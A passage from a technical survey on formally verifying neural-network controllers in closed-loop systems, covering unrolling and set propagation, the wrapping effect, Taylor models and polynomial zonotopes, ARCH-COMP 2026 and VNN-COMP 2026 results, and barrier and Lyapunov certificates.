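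Methods of this type still require a lot of computation. Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025), in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, write that the amount is often prohibitive and that many successful tools propagate sets instead. OvertPoly, their successor to OVERT, reduces the computation by leaving out parts of the plant that don't affect the variable in question and by using CROWN to tighten the bounds on each ReLU before encoding it. It can also number the pieces of a bound in binary, so that 1,000 pieces need 10 integer variables instead of 1,000.

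OvertPoly no longer needs logarithms to handle products. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, it can use four linear inequalities, which keep the product between max(0, x + y − 1) and min(x, y). At x = y = 0.5, they allow any value from 0 to 0.5, while the true product is 0.25. Akinwande and colleagues report that OvertPoly outperformed both OVERT and the set-propagation tool CORA on a group of ARCH-COMP benchmarks.

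### VerticalCAS

VerticalCAS is a closed-loop system related to the aircraft networks that Reluplex verified, but it advises on climbing and descending, while those networks advise on turning. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of the competition's 12 benchmarks.

An aircraft meets an intruder that flies level towards it. Once a second, a network receives the intruder's altitude relative to the aircraft (h), the aircraft's climb rate (v), and the number of seconds until the two lose horizontal separation. It scores nine advisories, and the system issues the one with the highest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", "do not climb", "do not descend", and six commands to climb or descend at 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute. (The report prints feet per second, evidently by mistake.) The system has nine networks, each with five layers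 of 20 ReLUs, and the previous advisory determines which one it uses next.

The pilot then chooses an acceleration a from a list that depends on the advisory. After "do not descend", for example, the choices are g/4, 7g/24 and g/3 upwards, where g is 32.2 feet per second squared. Some advisories allow only one choice. One second later, the state is

h' = h − v − a/2, v' = v + a.

The intruder starts between 129 and 133 feet below the aircraft, which is descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The previous advisory is "clear of conflict". The specification requires the vertical distance to be more than 100 feet after each of the next ten seconds, for every choice the pilot could make. The pilot can choose from up to three accelerations each second, so there are at most 3^10 = 59,049 sequences.

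The equations are linear, so unrolling VerticalCAS needs no approximation of the plant. A complete solver could in principle decide the full specification, with extra integer variables for the pilot's choices and the advisories, but the problem is large. The first step uses a known network, while each later step could use any of the nine. If the encoding includes all nine at each of those steps, ten steps contain 100 + 9 × 900 = 8,200 ReLUs.

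None of the tools in the 2026 competition solved the problem this way. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach propagated sets from one second to the next, and each fixed the pilot's behaviour in advance, which the organisers permitted for tools that could not efficiently cover every choice. The pilot either always takes the middle acceleration or always takes the worst one, which brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. With four descent rates, this makes eight instances. CORA verified three and found violations in the other five, each in less than a quarter of a second. CROWN-Reach got the same results. JuliaReach ran only the four instances with the middle acceleration and agreed on all of them.

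| Starting descent, feet per second | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration | Every choice by the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | verified | verified | not settled |
| 22.5 | verified | violated | false |
| 25.5 | violated | violated | false |
| 28.5 | violated | violated | false |

The last column follows from the other two. The specification covers every choice of acceleration, so one violating sequence refutes it, whichever rule produced that sequence. But a proof for one sequence leaves the others unproven. This is true even of the worst-case sequence, because the tools pick the worst acceleration separately at each second. A different acceleration could lead to a different advisory, and then to a path that neither rule produces.

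The instances were fast because fixing the pilot's behavior removes most of the uncertainty. As long as all the states in the set receive the same advisory, the climb rate is a single known number, and each step shifts the four-foot range of altitudes without widening it. CROWN-Reach checks at every step that the advisory is unique. As in Example B, almost none of the theoretically possible branches occur.

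The result for 22.5 feet per second shows how much the pilot's choice matters. Suppose the intruder starts 129 feet below and the system advises "do not descend" from the first second:

| Second | Intruder's altitude, gentlest acceleration (g/4) | Intruder's altitude, middle acceleration (7g/24) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −129.0 | −129.0 |
| 1 | −110.5 | −111.2 |
| 2 | −100.1 | −102.8 |
| 3 | −97.7 | −103.8 |

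The intruder is below, so the gentlest climb is the worst choice. It breaks the 100-foot limit at the third second, while the middle choice does not. Both outcomes agree with the reported results.

The other four violations come from the requirement rather than the networks, as was also the case for 35 of the aircraft networks that Reluplex tested. Applying the equations twice gives the altitude after two seconds as h − 2v − 1.5a_1 − 0.5a_2, where a_1 and a_2 are the first two accelerations. No advisory permits more than g/3, or 10.7 feet per second squared, so the pilot can change this altitude by at most 21.5 feet in either direction. With a descent of 28.5 feet per second, the intruder is then between 50 and 98 feet below, whatever the system advises. With a descent of 25.5, the violation is also unavoidable for starts close to 129 feet, where the pilot can achieve a separation of at most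 99.5 feet.

The requirement is also stricter than it needs to be to rule out near mid-air collisions. Sasaki and colleagues define such a collision as a separation of less than 100 feet vertically and less than 500 feet horizontally, but the specification covers only the vertical separation. The aircraft start 25 seconds away from losing their horizontal separation, so 15 seconds remain when the ten steps end, and none of the five violations is itself a near mid-air collision.

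The full specification is still undecided for a descent of 19.5 feet per second, and deciding it may not require one large constraint problem. CORA took between 0.1 and 0.25 seconds for each of the two sequences it checked. If the others took as long, checking all 59,049 sequences separately would take about two to three and a half hours, or longer if some of them led to sets of states that receive more than one advisory.

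## Propagating sets around the loop

Set propagation follows the closed loop one control period at a time. It starts from the set of permitted starting states, computes a set that contains every state the system can be in one period later, and repeats this up to the horizon. Unlike an unrolled query, the computation never contains more than one copy of the network. Each period has four steps:

1. Take a set X that contains every state the system can be in at the start of the period.
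2. Bound the controller's output over X with an approximation-based method such as CROWN.
3. Enclose every state the plant can pass through during the period while the controller holds its output constant, and check that this enclosure contains no unsafe state.
4. Enclose the states at the end of the period in a shape simple enough to serve as the next X.

A short induction shows that the procedure is sound, and Xie and Alanwar (2026) write it out in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*. The first X contains every starting state by definition. If X contains every state that real runs can reach at one step, then the next X contains every state they can reach one step later, because it encloses everything reachable from the current X. If no enclosure touches an unsafe state, the system is safe up to the horizon.

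If an enclosure touches an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive, as it is when DeepPoly's bounds are too loose. To refute a requirement, a tool needs an actual run that violates it, so CORA begins with random simulations. When one violates the requirement, CORA computes a rigorous enclosure of that run, because ordinary simulations have numerical errors.

### Losing the link between state and control

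The procedure can lose precision in three ways. The network analysis may allow outputs that the controller never produces. The plant calculation may pair a state with an output that the controller produces only at a different state. The simple shape at the end of the period may include states that no run reaches.

Suppose the state of Example B lies between −r and r. Interval arithmetic on the two ReLUs gives −r ≤ u ≤ r, which is exactly the range of the controller's outputs, so the network analysis adds no error. But if the plant calculation receives only this interval, it loses the link between x and u, as interval arithmetic did in the unrolled loop. It must allow x = r together with u = r, so its upper bound on x + 0.5u is 1.5r, while the true maximum is 0.5r. *Algorithm for rigorous integration of Delay Differential Equations* (2016) calls this kind of error the dependency problem.

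Linear bounds preserve the link because they express u in terms of x. Each ReLU has the upper line 0.5z + 0.5r, as in DeepPoly, and a lower line with slope 0 or 1. With slope 0 the bounds are

−0.5x − 0.5r ≤ u ≤ −0.5x + 0.5r.

Substituting them into x + 0.5u puts the next state between 0.75x − 0.25r and 0.75x + 0.25r, so the radius stays at r. With slope 1 the bounds are

−1.5x − 0.5r ≤ u ≤ −1.5x + 0.5r,

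and the next state lies between 0.25x − 0.25r and 0.25x + 0.25r. The radius is now 0.5r, which is the true value.

| What the plant calculation receives | Radius after one step | Radius after ten steps from r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| An interval for u | 1.5r | about 57.7 |
| Linear bounds with lower slope 0 | r | 1 |
| Linear bounds with lower slope 1 | 0.5r | about 0.001 |
| The exact formula u = −x | 0.5r | about 0.001 |

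With slope 0, the remaining error comes from the relaxation of the network. Yet for the network alone, slope 1 gives the looser bound. It allows u to be anywhere from −2r to 2r, twice the true range, while slope 0 gives exactly −r to r. A tool that chose slopes by how tightly they bound the controller's output would therefore pick slope 0, which is worse for the loop. DeepPoly's area rule also picks slope 0 here, so the analysis could run for any number of steps without showing that the state shrinks. For a slope s between 0 and 1, the new radius is (1 − s/2)r, so a tool that adjusted s to minimise this radius would choose s = 1.

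### The wrapping effect

Example B has only one state variable, so an interval fits any unbroken range of its values exactly. With two or more variables, the enclosure in step 4 adds an error of its own. The resulting growth is the wrapping effect.

*Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) uses a classic example, a square of width 0.1 that moves under the equations dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x. These equations turn the square around the origin without stretching it. After a turn of 45 degrees the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. If we turn this box by another 45 degrees and box it again, the width grows by √2 once more. After eight turns the true square is back where it began, still 0.1 wide, while the box has a width of

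0.1 × (√2)^8 = 1.6.

There is no network here, and every step is exact except for replacing each set with the smallest box that contains it.

Smaller steps make the growth worse. Boxing after a turn by an angle θ multiplies the width by |cos θ| + |sin θ|. With turns of 10 degrees, a full revolution takes 36 steps and widens the box about 200-fold. As the turns get smaller, the factor per revolution approaches e^(2π), or about 535. This is another reason a controller that acts more often can be harder to verify.

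A system can also be stable while its computed boxes grow without limit. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) studies the iteration x' = Ax + b, where A is a table of coefficients. The real states settle down if the spectral radius of A, its long-run growth factor per step, is below 1. For the boxes to settle down, the spectral radius of |A|, the same table with every minus sign removed, must also be below 1. If each step turns the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a fifth, the two values are 0.8 and about 1.13. After ten steps the true set has shrunk to about a tenth of its original width, while the box has grown to 3.4 times its original width. Many well-designed controllers make the state spiral inwards like this.

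Wrapping can also happen inside the network. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) shows that interval bounds passed from layer to layer can grow exponentially with depth, even when every layer is linear and preserves distances. The box around the controller's output may then be far too large before the analysis propagates it through the plant.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, measured how much precision a set-propagation tool loses in a neural closed loop. A ReLU network with two hidden layers of 128 units steered a simulated rover, whose estimates of its position and heading could be wrong by up to half a metre and 0.1 radians. The task was to find all the states from which the rover could hit a round obstacle within a given time. They compared NNV 2.0, which put a box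 around the set after every step, with a method that solves an equation for the worst case on a grid of a million points. NNV's set was 1.9 times as large as the grid method's for a horizon of half a second, and 3.2 times as large for two and a half seconds.

Lin and colleagues attribute the widening gap to wrapping. Some of it probably has other causes, because the grid method bounds the controller's output separately at each point, which also keeps the relaxation tight and the output closely tied to the state. However, the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, three state variables need a million points, and a quadrotor's twelve would need 10^24.

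A much older remedy, due to Lohner, is to let the box turn with the set. The tool stores a box together with the coordinate system in which it is upright, and updates that system at every step. The method also keeps the spread of the starting states separate from the small numerical errors that each step adds, as *Algorithm for rigorous integration of Delay Differential Equations* describes. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* tested the remedy on the turning square, using an algorithm that covers the final set with many small boxes. The algorithm needed more and more boxes over time when it discarded the orientation between steps, but with Lohner's method it needed 85 at each of the nine moments checked.

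### The first tools for neural closed loops

Some early tools avoided the relaxation error by propagating sets through the controller exactly, piece by piece, and then passing every piece to the plant. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022) explain in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* that this rarely lasted for many steps, because the number of pieces grew so quickly that the tools had to merge them into a single convex set or box. The merged set was often far too large.

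Verisig, a tool for controllers with sigmoid or tanh units, converted the whole controller into a hybrid automaton, a model that combines differential equations with discrete switches. The sigmoid s obeys the differential equation s' = s(1 − s), so each activation can be written in this form. Verisig then joined the automaton to the plant, and existing tools for physical systems could analyse the two together. The conversion is exact, but it adds a state variable for every neuron, and reachability analysis becomes very difficult with so many variables. The successor, Verisig 2.0, instead approximated each neuron by a Taylor polynomial.

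ReachNN and its later version ReachNN* approximate the whole controller by a single Bernstein polynomial and add a bound on the error. Sherlock, another early tool, fits its polynomial to sampled outputs of the controller. A polynomial in the state preserves the link between state and control, as the linear bounds do in Example B. But the accuracy of Bernstein polynomials improves slowly as their degree rises. For a sigmoid with inputs between −4 and 4, Xie and Alanwar measured an error of 0.059 at degree 8 and 0.010 at degree 64. POLAR, a later tool, uses Bernstein polynomials to approximate individual neurons rather than the whole controller.

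### Taylor models joined to linear bounds

A Taylor model represents each state variable as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval for everything the polynomial leaves out. For the turning square, write the starting state as x = 1 + 0.05a and y = 0.05b, with a and b between −1 and 1. After a turn of 45 degrees the state is

x = 0.707(1 + 0.05a + 0.05b), y = 0.707(−1 − 0.05a + 0.05b).

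This is exactly the turned square, because the same a and b appear in both lines. After eight turns the formulas are back to the original ones, so the set has not grown.

Approximating a nonlinear plant adds an error at each step, which the tool includes in the interval. For example, a tool might replace sin x with x − x³/6. If x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the error is at most 0.00026, so the tool adds the interval [−0.00026, 0.00026].

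According to Sasaki and colleagues, CROWN-Reach uses an existing library, Flow*, to compute Taylor models for the plant, and CROWN to compute linear bounds on the control in terms of the current state. It then combines the two symbolically. In Example B, this means substituting −1.5x ± 0.5r for u in x + 0.5u, where x is already a polynomial in the starting state. The result is again a polynomial plus an interval, which preserves the link between state and control. CROWN-Reach can also use α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that optimises the slopes of its lines. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant, but analyses the network with zonotopes.

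Taylor models take a lot of computation when there are many variables. A polynomial of degree 3 in twelve variables can have 455 terms, and a quadrotor needs one such polynomial for each of its twelve state variables. To limit the computation, JuliaReach keeps only first-order terms in the starting state on every 2026 benchmark for which its developers list this setting.

The interval part remains a box, so it still wraps. If it grows large, the next Taylor polynomial has to cover a wider range, and its larger error enlarges the interval again. For some functions, adding more terms does not help. The sigmoid becomes infinite at the imaginary numbers πi and −πi, so its Taylor series around 0 converges only for inputs between −π and π. Over the range from −4 to 4, Xie and Alanwar found that a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 had an error of 3.46, more than three times the difference between the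 sigmoid's smallest and largest values on that range. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree had an error of only 0.00044, because it is fitted to the whole range rather than at the midpoint.

Xie and Alanwar also tested degree-4 Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials on loops of 100 steps. In two loops with smooth nonlinear damping, the sets from the Taylor version blew up at steps 17 and 21, while the Chebyshev version proved safety for all 100. These two cases exaggerate the usual benefit, because Xie and Alanwar chose starting sets that were small enough for the Chebyshev version but too large for the Taylor version. On those loops and a pendulum, the largest starting set that the Chebyshev version could handle was 7 to 22% wider than the Taylor version's. With neural controllers on the cart on a spring, the gain was 25 to 67%. There was no gain with ReLU controllers, because neither kind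 of polynomial can follow a ReLU's corner at 0. All the results are for discrete-time systems.

### Polynomial zonotopes

A convex shape cannot closely fit a curved set, even if the shape turns with the set. In another example from *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, x stays constant while y grows at the rate x². States that start on the line segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) form the curve y = x² after one unit of time. Any convex set that contains this curve also contains the point (0, 1), which differs from every point on the curve by at least 0.618 in x or y. Covering the curve took 213 boxes at a tolerance of 0.3 and 46,421 at a tolerance of 0.02.

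A polynomial zonotope describes the same curve exactly, as all points (a, a²) with a between −1 and 1. Unlike an ordinary zonotope, it allows powers and products of the shared unknowns as well as weighted sums. Applying a polynomial to a polynomial zonotope gives another polynomial zonotope without any loss. CORA relies on this for both curved motion and networks.

Kochdumper and colleagues pass these sets through a network by replacing each activation with a quadratic curve and adding an interval for the error. For an unstable ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, one of their formulas gives the parabola that touches 0 at l, with slope 0 there, and equals u at u. In Example A, both ReLUs have inputs between −2 and 2, and the parabola is

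(z + 2)²/8.

It is never below the ReLU and never more than 0.5 above it, whereas a zonotope's strip has a height of 1. Adding the two parabolas gives

y ≤ 0.25·x1² + 0.25·x2² + x1 + 1 ≤ 2.5.

This is just enough to prove the property, but DeepPoly's bound of 3 is too loose. The convex relaxation barrier does not apply because the region around the parabola is not convex.

In Example B, the squares from the two ReLUs cancel and leave u = −x ± 0.25r. The next state is 0.5x ± 0.125r, with a radius of 0.625r. Ordinary zonotopes give u = −x ± 0.5r and a radius of 0.75r. Starting from r = 1, the radius after ten steps is about 0.009 with the quadratic curves and 0.056 with the zonotopes. Both analyses show that the state shrinks, but neither proves that x_10 ≤ 0.001, which linear bounds with the right slope do prove.

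The drawback is again the number of terms. Kochdumper and colleagues note that it grows with every layer and recommend reducing the set regularly in deep networks. A common way is to replace the least important terms with a box, which reintroduces some wrapping. In the experiments of Xie and Alanwar, this kind of limit on the representation mattered more than the choice of polynomial once both polynomials were reasonably accurate.

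### Splitting the starting set

A tool can also divide the starting set into small pieces and follow each one separately. With smaller pieces, fewer ReLUs are unstable, each polynomial has a shorter range to cover, and state and control can be mismatched by less. The pieces are independent, so the tool can process them in parallel.

In Example B, splitting works well with linear bounds but badly with intervals. If we split the range from −1 to 1 at 0, no ReLU is unstable on either half, so linear bounds become exact. With intervals, the radius of each piece still grows 57.7-fold in ten steps, so we would need about 2.5 million pieces of equal size to prove x_10 ≤ 0.001.

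The number of pieces also multiplies with each uncertain variable. Cutting every range in half gives 2 pieces for one variable and 64 for six. Participants in ARCH-COMP therefore cut mainly where it helps. For the double pendulum, CROWN-Reach cut each of the two angle ranges into five parts and each of the two speed ranges into three, giving 225 pieces. JuliaReach used 72 pieces of a different shape.

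### Training a controller that is easier to verify

Verification is easier if the controller reacts to small changes in its input in a regular way. ARCH-COMP tests this with a navigation task in which a robot has to avoid a square obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds. The task has two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs. The developers trained one on individual states with ordinary reinforcement learning. For the other, they represented uncertainty about each state as a set and adjusted the weights according to the outputs for the whole set.

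| Tool | Standard controller | Robustly trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | proven in 412 seconds | proven in 2.3 seconds |
| CROWN-Reach | proven in 135 seconds, 640 pieces | proven in 22 seconds, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | not proven | proven in 7.6 seconds |
| immrax | no result listed | proven in 33 seconds, 225 pieces |

CORA had to split the starting set repeatedly for the standard controller, which explains most of the difference between its times for the two controllers. The training also helps tools that represent sets very differently, so the benefit is not specific to one analysis. But only someone who can still change the controller can use this remedy, and the comparison covers one task and one pair of networks. Sasaki and colleagues compare how easy the two controllers are to verify, but not how well they steer.

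### ARCH-COMP 2026

All four tools in the 2026 competition propagate sets. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach covered most of the benchmarks. The fourth, immrax, tracks intervals or polytopes by rewriting the system as a larger one, so that a single run describes a whole enclosure. It is fast, taking 0.12 seconds on the cruise control benchmark compared with CORA's 3.2, but it has results for only six instances.

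Apart from the aircraft benchmark VerticalCAS, the competition had 15 instances. CORA and CROWN-Reach each proved 11 and refuted 2, and CORA left the other 2 open. JuliaReach proved 9 and refuted the same 2, which are an airplane model and a double pendulum with a controller labelled "more robust". That controller had to meet a stricter requirement than the one labelled "less robust". The three tools never gave opposite answers on the same instance.

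They differed most on the harder problems:

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | open after 6 seconds | proven in 67 seconds | proven in 825 seconds |
| Quadrotor | proven in 33 seconds | proven in 3,466 seconds | open |
| Spacecraft docking | open after 95 seconds | no result listed | open |
| CartPole | proven for a smaller starting set, 227 seconds | open after 6 seconds | no result listed |

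No single set representation was best. On the double pendulum, the two tools that use Taylor models succeeded after splitting the starting set, but CORA's polynomial zonotopes did not. CORA's run was short, so more splitting might have changed the outcome. On the quadrotor, CORA was about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach, which needed 1,024 pieces. The quadrotor has twelve state variables, six of them uncertain at the start, and its equations contain many products, sines and cosines. Polynomial zonotopes are designed for the curved sets that such equations produce. The times are only a rough guide, though, because each team adjusted its tool's settings for individual benchmarks.

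The docking problem has remained unsolved for another year. A network with two hidden layers of 256 tanh units controls a small spacecraft as it approaches another, and for 40 seconds the spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that depends on the distance between them. Simulations look stable, but the reachable set that CORA computes explodes. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit and describe the plant and controller as relatively simple. The limit's nonlinearity cannot be the whole explanation, because a set that keeps growing would also violate a linear limit.

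At the nearest and fastest corner of the starting set, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so a 2% error in the speed would make the proof fail. JuliaReach proved the requirement when its developers halved the range of starting speeds, which lowers the speed at that corner to about half the limit. This suggests that the narrow margin is part of the difficulty, although halving the range also makes the set easier to propagate.

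CartPole is hard for a different reason. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that its 500 control steps are so frequent that the sets become too loose, as they do with smaller steps for the turning square. CORA's proof covers a starting set with 40% of the original radius in each of the four dimensions, which is only about 2.6% of the original volume. The proof doesn't rule out failures that start in the rest.

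GoTube, which entered ARCH-COMP in 2024, handles long horizons differently. According to its developers' description in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024), it builds the enclosure at each moment by solving optimisation problems over the starting states, without carrying over errors from the previous enclosure. This avoids wrapping, but the result holds only with a chosen level of statistical confidence, so GoTube is not sound in the strict sense.

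JuliaReach also proved the quadrotor's requirement only for a reduced starting set, after its developers cut the radius in all six uncertain dimensions to 1% of the original. The competition correctly lists the original instance as open. But it lists CORA's CartPole result among the proven instances, with an asterisk, so a count of 11 proofs includes one for an easier problem.

The results from immrax concern slightly different systems. The benchmarks specify a controller that reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output in between, but immrax supports only controllers that react continuously. This difference can reverse the answer, as it does for the single pendulum. The other three tools proved that the sampled controller brings the pendulum into the required range within half a second and keeps it there until the end of the first second. With continuous control, immrax found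 a run that arrives too late. These answers can both be correct because they are about different loops. For the attitude-control benchmark, the competition report marks immrax's result as a violation in the table but as a proof in the text.

The controllers in the competition are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The list of proven, refuted and open instances is essentially the same as in 2025. JuliaReach has become much faster since then because its developers rewrote their software libraries. Its proof for the double pendulum took 14 minutes, down from 40, but the quadrotor and docking problems remained open for it.

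## Checking one step to cover all time

Unrolling and set propagation both follow the loop step by step, so their proofs cover only a finite number of steps. A proof can cover all time if it uses a set of states that the loop never leaves, or a quantity that falls at every step. The verifier then has to check only a statement about one step. Everett points out that such methods support a safety argument without estimating the reachable set.

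### Invariant sets, barrier functions and Lyapunov functions

Let F(x) = g(x, f(x)) be one full step of the loop, with controller f and plant g. A set I is invariant if

F(x) ∈ I for every x ∈ I.

If I contains every starting state, then it contains every state after one step, therefore every state after two steps, and so on for all time. If I also contains no unsafe state, the system is safe forever. In Example B, the interval from −1 to 1 is invariant because each step halves the state.

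The set of all safe states usually isn't invariant. A cart heading for a wall at speed v from distance d, with brakes that slow it by 1 m/s², needs v²/2 metres to stop. At d = 1 and v = 2, it hasn't hit the wall yet, but it can no longer stop in time. If the controller brakes fully, the states with v²/2 ≤ d form an invariant set. Finding such a set within the safe states is often the hardest part of the proof.

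A barrier function describes an invariant set by a formula. It is a function B that satisfies three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- B(F(x)) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0

The last condition makes the set where B ≤ 0 invariant. For the braking cart, B = v²/2 − d works for any starting state from which the cart can stop in time. For Example B, B(x) = |x| − 1.5 works if the state must stay below 2.

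A Lyapunov function shows that a loop settles at a resting point, here x = 0. It is a function V with V(0) = 0 and V(x) > 0 everywhere else, and it falls at every step. The most useful version of the condition requires it to fall by a fixed factor ρ below 1:

V(F(x)) ≤ ρ·V(x).

By induction, V(x_k) ≤ ρ^k·V(x_0) after k steps, so the proof bounds the rate of convergence as well as showing that the system converges. In practice, a verifier checks the condition on a bounded region D. The proof then covers the states in D where V is at most some level c, and it must also show that the next state from each of them is in D. Otherwise, a run could reach a state where the verifier has not checked the condition.

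### Example B with six ReLUs

For Example B, take V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the absolute value of x written as a small network. The claim to verify, for x between −1 and 1, is

V(x') ≤ 0.6·V(x).

The query contains two ReLUs for the controller, two for V(x) and two for V(x'). One case split, at x = 0, settles all six:

| Case | u | x' | V(x') | 0.6·V(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0 | −x | 0.5x | 0.5x | 0.6x |
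| x ≤ 0 | −x | 0.5x | −0.5x | −0.6x |

In both cases V(x') is at most 0.6·V(x), and x' stays between −1 and 1. Therefore |x| ≤ 0.6^k after k steps, for every k. Unrolling ten steps took 20 ReLUs, while this query has six and covers any number of steps.

The result is weaker at any particular step. After ten steps it gives |x| ≤ 0.006, which does not prove the earlier property x_10 ≤ 0.001. It proves that bound only from step 14 onwards. A verifier could also prove the claim with 0.5 in place of 0.6, which would be enough for step ten, but only if its bounds were exact, because the two sides of the inequality would be equal everywhere.

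A loose bound may make the one-step check fail. But if the check succeeds, every step of the induction uses the same inequality, so the looseness cannot build up over time and there is no wrapping effect.

### What remains hard

The query must cover every state in the invariant set, so it usually has more unstable ReLUs than a query about a small starting set. It also combines several networks. The certificate (a barrier or Lyapunov function) appears twice, so a controller with 300 ReLUs and a certificate with 100 give a total of 500, plus whatever the plant requires.

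A counterexample to the Lyapunov condition is a point where V(x') > 0.6·V(x). Both sides are 0 at the resting point, x = 0, so a solver that replaces > with ≥, as the encoding for Reluplex does, will return that point as a counterexample. Near 0 the two sides differ by only 0.1·|x|, so a solver with a tolerance of one millionth cannot reliably decide the condition when |x| is below 0.00001.

One remedy is to leave out a small neighbourhood of 0 and prove separately that this neighbourhood is invariant. Runs then fall until they enter it and never leave, although the proof no longer shows that they converge to 0 itself. Another is to allow a small slack ε and prove V(x') ≤ 0.6·V(x) + ε. Adding up the slack over all the steps gives

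|x| ≤ 0.6^k + 2.5ε,

so a slack of one millionth leaves the state within 2.5 millionths of 0 in the long run.

A check may also fail because of the certificate. Suppose the controller of Example B drives the plant x' = x + 1.5u. The state now changes sign at each step but still halves in size, so the loop settles just as quickly. The function V(x) = ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x) equals 1 at x = 1 and 1.5 at the next state, −0.5. The verifier correctly reports a violation of the Lyapunov condition, even though the run from x = 1 is harmless. By contrast, a violation of an exact unrolled query is always a real unsafe run.

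### Learning from the counterexamples

The usual response is to correct the certificate and check it again. A learner proposes a function, a verifier searches for a state that violates the condition, and the learner adds that state to its training data. This repeats until the verifier finds no violations.

Suppose the learner in this example chooses a and b in V(x) = a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x), and first proposes a = 1, b = 3. The counterexample x = 1 shows that V(−0.5) must be less than V(1), which means 0.5b < a. The learner might then try a = 1, b = 1.5. Now V falls by a quarter at the next step from a positive state and by two thirds from a negative one, so V(x') ≤ 0.75·V(x) everywhere and the second check succeeds. One counterexample was enough because the learner had only two numbers to choose. A network has thousands, and changing them to fix a violation at one state may cause a violation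 at another.

*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) summarizes earlier work on such learning. Most methods handled fewer than four state variables. Some handled four to eight, but only for systems whose variables are successive derivatives of a single quantity. Two earlier studies verified Lyapunov functions for a humanoid and a quadrotor with six state variables each, but training took hours and the regions covered were small.

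Their own method learns a value function W. If h(x) ≤ 0 means that a state is safe, W(x) is the largest value that h takes along the whole run from x. For the braking cart h = −d, and W works out as v²/2 − d, the same as the barrier function above. An exact value function would need no further check. A network only approximates it, so the verifier has to prove two properties for every state with W(x) ≤ 0:

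- h(x) ≤ 0, so the state is safe now
- W(F(x)) ≤ 0, so the next state is in the set too

In a two-variable test problem, the network's set after ordinary training was larger than the true safe region, so some states in it were certain to lead to a violation.

Yang and colleagues identify three obstacles to handling larger systems. First, counterexamples become very sparse as the number of state variables grows, yet a single one defeats the proof. Second, a complete verifier returns only one counterexample per run, so it is a slow source of training data. They therefore search for violations in batches by following gradients, which takes less compute, and call the verifier only when this search finds hardly any more. Third, the search often stalls at the edge of the set because the next step would leave it, so they turn the search direction to run along the edge.

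The set also tends to shrink during training. The empty set trivially meets both conditions, so a learner can remove counterexamples just by excluding states from the set, and in some of their experiments the set disappeared. To counter this, they look for safe states just outside the set that enter it in one step, and train the network to include them. In Example B, if the set is the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, the state 0.8 moves to 0.4, so it belongs in the set too.

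The last obstacle is that verifying a fairly small network for a system with four state variables could take more than two hours. The check uses mixed-integer solving, whose running time depends heavily on how many linear pieces the network has. The first stage of training therefore penalises differences between the activation patterns of neighbouring states, which reduces the number of pieces.

With these measures, they obtained verified functions for all nine of their control tasks, which have two to six state variables. Lin and colleagues argue that constructing the barrier remains a key difficulty for barrier methods in general. They also note that one variant, designed for controllers with imprecise sensors, may have no solution if the sensor error is too large.

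### Certificates as competition benchmarks

Once the controller, plant and certificate are combined into one network, the one-step condition is an ordinary query that any verifier can attempt. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two such benchmarks.

The cersyve benchmark comes from Yang and colleagues' control tasks. Each task has two certificates, one from the first stage of training and one from after the corrections. The competition used 12 of these networks, each with roughly 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and allowed about a minute and a half per query. The input set is the whole bounded state space.

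In lsnc_relu, a network controls a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. The developers of the verifier α,β-CROWN proposed the benchmark and trained the controller and its Lyapunov function together. Its 80 queries all concern one network, listed with only 275 parameters. Each covers a ring of states,

c1 < V(x) < c2,

with randomly chosen limits and about half a minute to answer. If c1 is above 0, the ring leaves out the troublesome neighbourhood of the resting point.

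| Tool | cersyve: proven | cersyve: violated | lsnc_relu: proven | lsnc_relu: violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6 | 6 | 68 | 12 |
| Vibecheck | 6 | 6 | 68 | 12 |
| NeuralSAT | 6 | 6 | no result listed | no result listed |
| PyRAT | 5 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| CORA | 5 | 6 | no result listed | no result listed |
| ACT | 3 | 6 | no result listed | no result listed |
| NNV | 1 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 6 | no result listed | no result listed |

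SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs a gradient attack and then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without case splits. It found every violation in cersyve but proved nothing, so bounds alone are evidently too loose over a whole state space. α,β-CROWN combines such bounds with branch and bound, splitting the problem wherever the bounds are too loose and trying again on each part. It proved each of the six valid certificates in one to three seconds and found each violation in about 0.2 seconds.

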